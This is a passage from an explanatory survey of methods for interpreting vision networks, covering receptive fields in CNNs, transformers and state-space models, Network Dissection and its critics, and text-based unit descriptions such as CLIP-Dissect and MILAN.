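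*UniConvNet* argues that the shape of the field matters too. It found that the wide fields of two other large-filter networks, SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, did not fade steadily from the centre. Either some pixels in odd places had a strong influence, or near and distant pixels had similar influence. UniConvNet-T, whose field is closer to a Gaussian, reaches 84.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.5 per cent for SLaK-T and 83.2 per cent for UniRepLKNet-T. But UniConvNet-T builds on InternImage-T, which reaches 83.5 per cent, so the shape of the field can explain at most part of its lead.

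In a vision transformer, the theoretical field covers the whole image from the first layer on, so only measurement can show which parts matter. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers of four to six layers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. They took gradients from the central units of each layer and measured how widely these spread over the image. In untrained models, the fields were about the same size in every layer. After training, they grew from layer to layer, and more so in models that had seen more waves. In a CNN, by contrast, fields grow with depth even before training.

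State-space models such as Mamba are a newer alternative to transformers. They process the patches of an image one after another, like words in a text. At patch t, a layer updates a hidden state h, a list of numbers that carries information from earlier patches, and computes the output y from it:

```
h(t) = A(t)·h(t − 1) + B(t)·x(t)
y(t) = C(t)·h(t)
```

Here x(t) is the patch, and the network computes the matrices A, B and C from the input. An earlier patch s can affect y(t) only through the product of the A matrices from step s + 1 to step t. In Mamba, the entries of these matrices lie between 0 and 1, so influence fades with the number of steps. If the model reads a 14 × 14 grid row by row, the patch to the left is one step away but the patch above is 14 steps away, so the receptive field tends to stretch along the row. Patches after t don't affect y(t).

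Many models get around this limit by scanning the image in several directions. *SF-Mamba* (Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single scan, which is faster, and adds a token at each end of the sequence. It swaps the two tokens after each block, so the one that has collected information from the whole image moves to the front, where every patch in the next block can use it. A gradient map of such a block can cover the whole image even though all the information from later patches has come through a single summary token.

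Recent papers compare these architectures using gradients averaged over many images. *VisionHOPE* (2026) sums the positive activations at the four central positions in the output of the network's second block, then computes the gradient of that sum with respect to each input pixel. It discards negative gradients and averages the resulting maps over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The measured receptive field is compact for ResNet-50, concentrated around the centre for the transformer DeiT-S, and strongly directional for the state-space model Vim-S.

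Khadka and Santosh (2026), in *MFil-Mamba*, made a similar comparison that included their own network. They describe the fields by eye, and they also list each network's accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Type | Average field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | transformer | global, centred | 79.8% |
| Swin-T | transformer with attention limited to windows | local | 81.3% |
| VMamba-T | state-space model with four scans | global, with a cross-shaped pattern | 82.6% |
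| MambaVision-T2 | state-space model with attention | mostly local | 82.7% |
| MFil-Mamba-T | state-space model with learned filters | global, with a strong centre | 83.2% |

The networks differ in many other ways, so the table cannot show how much a wide field helps. But width clearly does not determine accuracy, since MambaVision-T2, whose field is mostly local, does about as well as VMamba-T. Papers also disagree on what a good field looks like. *UniConvNet* favours a steady decline from the centre, while *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) presents its own network's uniform field as an advantage.

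A wide average field is also weak evidence that any particular unit uses distant content. The procedure in *VisionHOPE* adds up all the features at a position, so the map describes the layer as a whole, and a few units with wide fields could account for its outer parts. Different units or images could also contribute different distant regions to the average. And a gradient measures a unit's sensitivity to small changes in a distant pixel, which may depend more on overall brightness than on an object there. To test whether a lamp unit uses the bed across the room, one would have to cover or replace the bed and see whether the unit's value changes.

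### A separate field for every image

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses an instance-specific effective receptive field instead of an average. The field is a map for one image that scores each pixel or patch by its contribution to one hidden value or group of values. The method for CNNs comes from the same team's earlier paper, *Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024). It treats the values of all the filters at one position in a layer as a single vector v.

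Before the activation function, v is a sum of contributions from the positions in the layer below that the filters cover. The share of each contribution c, called its sharing ratio, measures how far it points in the same direction as v:

```
share of c = (c · v) / (v · v)
```

Suppose three positions contribute (4, 2), (0, 3) and (−1, −1). Their sum is v = (3, 4), and v · v = 25. Each position's share is the dot product of its contribution with v, divided by v · v. The shares are 20/25 = 0.80, 12/25 = 0.48 and −7/25 = −0.28, which add up to 1. The field of v is the sum of the fields of the three lower positions, each multiplied by its share. At the bottom of the network, the field of a pixel is the pixel itself.

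Working through all the layers gives a sum over paths, as in the theory of Luo and colleagues, but each path contributes a product of sharing ratios instead of weights. The ratios change from image to image, so the field does too. The calculation uses the whole vector at a position, so all filters there share the same field. The method can show that two photographs activated a position for different reasons, but it can't distinguish a lamp filter from a curtain filter at the same position.

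For transformers, Kim, Han and Kwak use AttnLRP, which traces a single value backwards. At each step, it divides the value among the inputs that produced it, including those that arrived through attention. They apply it to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

The usual way to interpret such a feature is to look at the patches where it is most active. This fails when the activations are scattered over the image, which can happen because attention moves information between patches. In one photograph, a feature that the researchers call "Despair" is most active on a patch of bare floor, but its field highlights spilled pills elsewhere. Another feature is active at seemingly arbitrary places, while its fields highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another,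 and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim, Han and Kwak interpret it as a feature for the number three. The method is most useful for features of the class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image, because that token has no position in the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, checked by hand how common such features are. They looked at the first 100 features in each layer of a large transformer and counted those whose most active patches did not match their fields. They found few before layer 9, all of them class-token features, but about 14 per cent at layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. They also report that "Despair" fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. The field shows only that both contributed in a given picture, so confirming that both are needed would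 require removing the face and the pills separately.

### How well the fields find the evidence

Both papers check the fields with an insertion test, which is roughly occlusion in reverse. The test starts with a blank image, adds patches of the original from highest-scoring to lowest, and records how quickly the feature's activation recovers. In most layers, adding patches in the field's order restored the activation faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active. AttnLRP gave the best order, followed closely by integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Plain gradients, the basis of most effective receptive fields, did worse.

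This is decent evidence that the fields identify patches that are enough to activate a feature. But a mostly blank image looks very different from the network's training photographs, and a feature might respond differently to the same patches in their normal surroundings. In 2025 the team called its method Causal Feature Explanation. By 2026 the team had renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, and they say explicitly in the later paper that they do not claim to identify causes in a formal sense.

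For CNNs, Kim, Han and Kwak test the fields only indirectly. They combine the fields of all positions in the last convolutional layer into a heat map for a class, using weights based on Grad-CAM, an older heat-map method. They measure fidelity, the correlation between the importance a map assigns to a set of pixels and the change in the class score when those pixels are replaced. On 752 ImageNet photographs, their best maps scored 0.206 for the network VGG16 and 0.142 for ResNet-50. The best of twelve other methods, LayerCAM, scored 0.199 and 0.135.

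The lead is small, and all the scores are low, since 1 would mean perfect agreement. These maps have a resolution of only 28 × 28. At the full 224 × 224, fidelity falls to 0.069 and 0.082, below that of several coarser methods, though the detailed maps are among the most stable when noise is added to the image.

The advantage is clearer across activation functions. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method had the highest fidelity for all six functions tested. For ReLU, its fidelity was 0.078, compared with 0.064 for the next best method. The method needs no special rule for each function because it splits the vector before the network applies the activation function.

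## Matching units to labelled visual concepts

A receptive field shows where a unit's input comes from. To find out what the unit responds to there, researchers compare its activity with concepts that people can name. Either people look at the image regions that excite the unit most, or a program compares the unit's activity with images in which the concepts are already outlined. With both methods, many units match a concept far better than chance. Researchers disagree about whether the match is close enough to call such a unit a detector.

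### Asking people to name the pattern

In a 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name the theme of each unit's top 60 image segments and mark any that did not fit. The workers then assigned each theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. Each set also contained three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could not submit their answers until they had marked these as not fitting.

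A unit's precision is the share of segments that fit its theme. A unit counted as having a clear theme if its precision was above 75 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer met this threshold. More of these units responded to simple elements and colours in the early layers, pool1 and pool2, while more responded to objects and scenes in conv4 and pool5.

The network trained on Places had more object and scene units, and the one trained on ImageNet had more units for colours and object parts, even though only the ImageNet labels name objects. This is probably because scenes consist of objects, so detecting a bed is a good way to recognise a bedroom. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deleting objects from photographs, one at a time, for as long as the network still gave the right label. The bed was among the objects left at the end in 87 per cent of the bedrooms.

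Zhou and colleagues also compared the objects found in pool5 with those in 8,220 scene photographs in which the objects were fully outlined. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in the photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative clue. So the number of units for an object seems to depend more on how useful the object is for the task than on how common it is. But 115 of the 256 pool5 units in the Places network did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues say that the network may also use textures or parts.

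### Network Dissection

Asking people takes too long for networks with thousands of units, so Bau and colleagues automated the comparison in Network Dissection. The method treats each unit as a program for outlining one concept and measures how well it does. The reference outlines come from Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images that combines five existing datasets. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program assigns every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

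| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Broden has 1,197 concepts in total. The rows add up to more than that, presumably because some words appear in several categories. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
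2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by interpolating between its values, and mark the pixels above that level as active.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either. This is the intersection over union (IoU). The counts run over the whole dataset, leaving out images that have no labels in the concept's category.
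5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit has 1,000 active pixels, the concept "water" covers 3,000 pixels, and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. The unit passes easily, even though 60 per cent of its active pixels show something else and it misses 87 per cent of the water.

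To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that at least one unit detects. They call this the number of unique detectors. Fifteen units that all detect buildings would add only one to this count.

### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues had people check the labels for AlexNet trained on Places. They took the phrases that people had written for each unit in the earlier crowd study, and kept the units for which raters agreed that the phrase was valid. New raters then saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label, and said whether it described most of the patches. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, adds that the raters did not know which kind of label they were judging.

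| Layer | Units with a valid human phrase | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The last column covers only units that people could describe. At conv5, the label was accepted for 71 per cent of 194 such units, which is about 138 units, or 54 per cent of the layer. Acceptance there was highest for scenes, at 86 per cent, and lowest for textures, at 39 per cent. Broden often had no suitable label for conv1 units, because its simplest concepts are colours and textures and it has no entry for a plain edge or line. One conv4 unit that people described as responding to horizontal lines was labelled "crosswalk".

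Like the crowd study, this check covered only each unit's strongest responses.

### Which networks have more detectors

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks. Deeper architectures had more unique detectors, with ResNet having the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The longer account ranks DenseNet, another deep design, between ResNet and VGG. Training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet.

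But these layers have different numbers of units, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, the number of detectors rose a lot while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Ranked by unique detectors per unit, VGG comes first instead of ResNet.

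The training task also matters. Some networks learn without human labels, for example by reordering shuffled pieces of an image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, because it never received colour as input.

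Zhou and colleagues also followed individual units while they retrained a network on a different task. When they switched AlexNet's training from ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their labels. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. For most of the units that changed label, the old and new concepts had some visual similarity, usually in shape or texture. This suggests that a unit labelled "dog" can be responding to a simpler pattern that dogs share with other things.

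In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied a revised procedure to VGG-16 trained on Places. They marked the top 1 per cent of activations instead of the top 0.5 per cent, and replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation network that covers 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts, slightly more than in the last layer.

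Unit 150 in the last layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. The Places training set has no "airplane" label, but it does include airfields, hangars and runways. To check the unit's label on new images, Bau and colleagues used a threshold on its highest activation in each ImageNet photograph to separate the two airplane classes from the other 998. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it, was 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

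### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single label describes a unit badly if the unit responds to several things or to only some examples of a concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore labels units with logical formulas. One unit in a ResNet-18 trained on Places gets the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Each operator changes the set of pixels the label covers. In the example above, "water" alone had an IoU of 0.11. Suppose "river" covers another 500 pixels, of which 300 are active. "Water OR river" then covers 3,500 pixels and shares 700 with the unit, so the IoU is 700/3,800, or 0.18. Suppose also that 1,900 of the 3,500 pixels are blue and 100 of those are active. Adding "AND NOT blue" leaves 1,600 pixels with 600 shared, which raises the IoU to 600/2,000, or 0.30.

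Mu and Andreas use beam search because there are too many formulas to try them all. They take the 10 best single concepts, extend each with every other concept and operator, keep the 10 best results, and repeat. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

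Part of the increase is automatic. A search that allows longer formulas can still choose a short one, so the best possible score can only stay the same or go up. A better score therefore doesn't show that the formula describes one coherent pattern. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31 per cent were polysemantic. The others, 88 units, fell into three groups:

- 50 responded to concepts with related meanings, such as different kinds of tower.
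- 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe vertical rails, which Broden does not label.
- 10 responded to a restricted version of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

The network was also somewhat more accurate on images that activated units with a high IoU (the correlation was 0.31). This does not show that those units caused the higher accuracy, because photographs with large, clear objects may be easier both to classify and to match with an outline.

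### Weaker activations

Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas both leave out 99.5 per cent of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searches for a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

For the last layer of a ResNet-18, 93 per cent of the formulas in the lowest range were vague combinations such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The same kind of formula appeared for every range in untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues treat it as the search's default output when a unit responds to nothing in particular. These formulas also had the highest scores. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, partly because common colours cover much of every image. A high IoU therefore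 does not show that a label is informative, especially when the label covers a large area.

In the higher activation ranges, many units became more specific. One responded to streets in general at moderate levels and to streets in particular settings at high levels. Others matched unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as a unit that matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic if its labels were unrelated in any of the five ranges. By that definition, about 85 per cent of 128 units were polysemantic, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found in the top range. Both figures depend on personal judgement, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many units look coherent only because researchers examine their strongest responses.

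### Searching for the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops combinations that score poorly at first but would score well with one more concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first method that is certain to find the best formula within a maximum length, which the paper sets at three concepts. For each partial formula, the method calculates the highest IoU that any extension of it could reach. If another formula is guaranteed to score higher than that, the method discards the partial formula and all its extensions. With Broden's concepts, this takes about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search, whereas trying every formula would take about 400 million hours.

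Beam search failed to find the optimal formula for 9 per cent of the units in a ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet. But the optimal formulas scored only slightly higher. For the ResNet units where the formulas differed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. So the search is not the main reason for the low scores. Either the units do not respond to short combinations of Broden's concepts, or the outlines and the threshold make real matches score low.

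Sometimes two formulas score the same but suggest different things about a unit. Beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for one unit, which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so this is untested. The optimal method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the dining room exclusion only to flowers, and the dataset does contain flowers in dining rooms.

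### Are these units object detectors?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual measures make units look more selective than they are. They recorded the activations of 5,210 units in AlexNet on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Unit 1199 of layer fc6 looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98 per cent. Its class selectivity is also high, at 0.92. This is the difference between the unit's average activation for the class and its average for all other images, divided by the sum of the two averages.

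But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 others. Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but also more of the other photographs. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other photographs above it. The highest informedness was 0.82, but they report that more than 99 per cent of the photographs above the corresponding threshold were not monarchs.

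Much of that last figure is due to the rarity of monarchs. A threshold that caught 91 per cent of them and let through only 9 per cent of the other photographs would also have an informedness of 0.82. But about 98 per cent of the photographs above it would still show something else, because there are 580 other photographs for every monarch. Similarly, if the balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent for Bau and colleagues' airplane unit holds equally for airplanes and for everything else, roughly 99 per cent of the ImageNet photographs above its threshold contain no airplane. The two groups therefore disagree more about how to label these units than about how they behave.

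Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none of the three reached a precision of 75 per cent, and for one of them, none of the 60 photographs that activated it most was labelled as a bus. This test is somewhat harsh, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label and a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. Even so, that last unit seems unlikely to be a good bus detector.

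Gale and colleagues concede that whether to call a unit a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. A unit might qualify if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They found no hidden unit that came close to separating a class perfectly. In the best case, 8 per cent of a class's photographs activated the unit more strongly than any photograph from another class. They think unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than elsewhere, which fits the evidence better than "butterfly detector".

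### How low is 0.04?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Bau and colleagues set the overlap cut-off at 0.04 without explaining why, and that even their best examples reach only about 0.30. In the ResNet, only a small share of the units passed, about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and plays the concept's role in the network's decisions, so that removing the unit would impair those decisions. The overlap test addresses only the first condition.

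An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is high enough to show a real association between a unit and a concept, but much too low to show that the unit detects most examples of the concept or responds to little else. A unit that fired at random on 0.5 per cent of the pixels would have an expected IoU of at most 0.005 for any concept, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level. But if a unit's active area and a concept are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share only 8 per cent of their pixels, and an IoU of 0.30 means that they share 46 per cent.

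The fixed threshold also limits the score. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5 per cent of them cannot score above 0.10, even if every active pixel is on the concept. Part of the low score is therefore due to the procedure. But La Rosa and colleagues also found that, for Network Dissection labels in their ResNet-18, on average only 14 per cent of a unit's active area lay on the labelled concept, and the active area covered only 15 per cent of the concept. The average IoU of these labels was 0.05, so many were close to the cut-off or below it.

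Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. This is a good defence of the comparisons between networks, but not of any single unit's label. The best evidence for individual units is the human check and the airplane test on new photographs. Bau and colleagues also report that removing a few matching units from VGG-16 makes it much worse at recognising related scenes, which bears on Freiesleben's second condition.

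The 37 airplane units are a weaker objection because, like the lamp units in the crowd study, they may differ in ways that Broden has no labels for. Researchers still use the cut-off. For example, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) counts a detector as interpretable if its IoU is above 0.04.

### The limits of a fixed vocabulary

Bau and colleagues point out that if Broden has no label for a pattern, a unit that responds only to that pattern will either fail the test or get the name of something similar. A low count of detectors can therefore mean that a layer's units respond to mixtures, or to clear patterns that nobody has labelled.

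The labels also depend on the choice of images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran Network Dissection on the same units with two collections of outlined photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 units that responded strongly with either collection, 69 got very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels, so few of the differences could come from polysemantic units, with each collection picking up a different one of a unit's concepts. For most of the others, at least one of the labels must have been a poor match, chosen because the collection contained nothing better.

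*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses segmentation models that can outline whatever a user describes in words, including things they weren't trained on. This avoids the slow work of outlining thousands of new concepts by hand. For example, a user can test a unit for vertical rails without outlining any rails. But the models' outlines can be inaccurate. The segmentation network in the 2020 study of VGG-16 had an average IoU of 0.23 with human outlines of objects, so even a unit that matched the real objects perfectly could have received a low score.

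These methods also need a feature map to compare with the outlines. *CoSy* (2024) notes that they apply mainly to convolutional units. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a vision transformer by treating the grid of a unit's token values as its feature map. However, attention can move information between patches, so a unit could respond to an object and still fail the overlap test because its activity is on a different patch.

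## Describing units in free text and checking the descriptions

Unlike Network Dissection, newer methods don't need images with outlined concepts. They use models trained on images and text to describe a unit in ordinary words. The descriptions are nearly always plausible, but checking them is harder because nobody knows the right answer for a hidden unit.

### Learning from people's descriptions

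Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model to describe units as people do. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, they took the 15 images that activated the unit most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in its top 1 per cent. Three people then described what the regions had in common.

Their method, MILAN, learns two probabilities from these 60,000 descriptions. One is p(d | E), the probability that a person would use the phrase d for a particular set of regions E. The other is p(d), the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely phrases and picks the one with the highest score:

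```
score = log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)
```

The second term favours specific phrases over vague ones. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.02 both for this unit and for units in general, while "splashes of water" has 0.015 for this unit but only 0.0001 in general. Subtracting the second term amounts to dividing a phrase's probability for this unit by p(d) to the power 0.2, which gives 0.044 for "objects" and 0.095 for "splashes of water". MILAN therefore picks "splashes of water", even though "objects" is more probable for this unit.

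Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four networks, leaving each one out of the training data in turn. MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 on a measure of text similarity to descriptions written by people, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Some of its mistakes were large. For example, it described a unit as "noodle dishes" when people said the unit's top images showed instruments, food and yellow and green animals.

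The descriptions also let researchers search a network by keyword. Hernandez and colleagues searched for units described with words such as "face" and "nose" in networks trained on ImageNet images with blurred faces, then inspected the units by hand. They found 142 units that responded to faces, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. In another network, trained on photographs that often had the class name printed in a corner, they searched for units described with "text", "word" or "letter". Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on photographs with misleading names. The descriptions were accurate enough to be useful, though each was based on only 15 images.

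### CLIP-Dissect on five photographs

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of human descriptions. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and the two lists are similar when the text fits the image. CLIP-Dissect needs a set of images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of candidate words, such as the 20,000 most common in English.

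Suppose we have five photographs and three candidate words. For each photograph, CLIP's scores give each word a probability p, and the three probabilities add up to 1. We also run the photographs through the network under study and average the unit's feature map to get one activation per photograph. Each of the photographs with the highest activations gets a weight m, which represents the chance that it is an example of what the unit responds to.

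| Photograph | Activation | Weight m | "lamp" | "bedroom" | "room" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Bedside lamp | 7.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Living room with a lamp | 6.9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Bed without a lamp | 1.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Beach | 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Product of factors** | | | 0.111 | 0.003 | 0.132 |
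| **Average product in the layer** | | | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| **Ratio** | | | 5.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Each photograph contributes the factor 1 + m(p − 1), which is p when the weight m is 1 and 1 when m is 0. For "lamp", the product is 0.55 × 0.46 × 0.44 = 0.111. "Room" has a higher product, but it also fits the top photographs of many other units. Dividing each word's product by its average across all units in the layer corrects for this and gives "lamp" the highest ratio. The logarithm of this ratio is the similarity score that Oikarinen and Weng call SoftWPMI. In their experiments, the top 100 images have weights from 0.998 down to 0.97, and all others have a weight of 0.

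The choice of score strongly affects accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng tested several scores on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, SoftWPMI gave the correct label for 95 per cent of the units, while cosine similarity, which compares the activations with CLIP's scores across all the images, did so for only 16 per cent. CLIP-Dissect is also fast, labelling five layers in under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection.

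Hidden units are harder to name, and in a check of 500, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5 per cent. CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active, and it works poorly on specialist images that CLIP handles badly.

It can also name things that are not in the images. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of birds, it found the right species for 22 of 59 output units that detect birds. This is useful when the images are limited, but it means a unit can be labeled "heron" without anyone having tested it on a heron. The score also does not fall if the unit does not respond to most lamps. In the toy example, adding a hundred more lamp photographs with low activations would not change the product for "lamp", because each would get a weight of 0.

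### Longer descriptions and automated experiments

Single words are often too crude for units in the middle layers. Describe-and-Dissect, a method from Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, writes phrases with a chain of existing models:

1. Add crops of the regions where the unit is most active to the original images, and select the images and crops that activate it most.
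2. Have an image-captioning model describe each one, and have a language model, GPT-3.5, write five phrases that summarise what most of the captions share.
3. Have an image generator draw ten pictures for each phrase, and run them through the network. The winning phrase is the one whose pictures best combine high activation with similarity to the unit's original top images.

In one study, online workers chose the method's description as the best more than twice as often as its closest competitor's. The third step can reveal that a phrase describes only the background of the original photographs. But it only compares the five phrases with one another, so it selects one even if none fits the unit.

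MAIA (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent choose the experiments. An agent is a model that can run other programs and act on the results. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIA as combining software tools into a series of experiments on a unit. For a supposed lamp unit, such an agent might generate a lit lamp, an unlit lamp and a bright window. If the window also activated the unit, the agent could then test other bright patches, whereas a fixed procedure would not adapt to the result.

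### A unit as a weighted sum of concepts

All these methods start from a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They set each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most, the number MILAN uses, accounted for only 0.26 per cent of the unit's total effect, and the top 100, the number CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5 per cent. A unit's effect on an image in its top 100 was nearly eight times its effect on an average image, but 100 images are too few to make up much of the total. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31 per cent and the top half for 77 per cent.

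Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit's whole range of activations with a weighted sum of concepts. For every image, they estimate the probability that each concept is present, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They then fit weights that predict the unit's activation from these probabilities, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search adds one concept at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another concept would hardly improve the prediction.

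The description of unit 136 in the last block of the ResNet-50 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The unit activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, which a description based on the top images would have missed.

### Predicting activations on new images

A weighted sum gives a numerical prediction for every image, so it is easy to test by simulation. A person or model that has only the description predicts the unit's activation on images that were not used to write it. Bills and colleagues used this test on language models in 2023, and Oikarinen and Weng adapted it to images. If their simulator gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "snowmobile", 0.1 for "ski" and 0.2 for "sled", the predicted activation from these three terms is 2.50 + 0.26 + 0.39 = 3.15, after each probability is multiplied by its weight. For a single-phrase description,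 the prediction is the probability of that phrase.

The first score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For the second, Oikarinen and Weng replace the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how well the network still works. On this score, weighted sums did more than three times as well as earlier methods. Part of the advantage probably comes from their length, since they can use up to ten concepts with fitted weights. Oikarinen and Weng also use different models to write and test the descriptions, so that one model's error about a word does not automatically produce a high score. But both models are versions of SigLIP, so they may share some errors.

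### Generating images from the description

*CoSy* tests a description by having an image generator make pictures from it, then comparing the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. The comparison produces two scores. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph, so a useless description scores about 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation for the generated pictures minus that for the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

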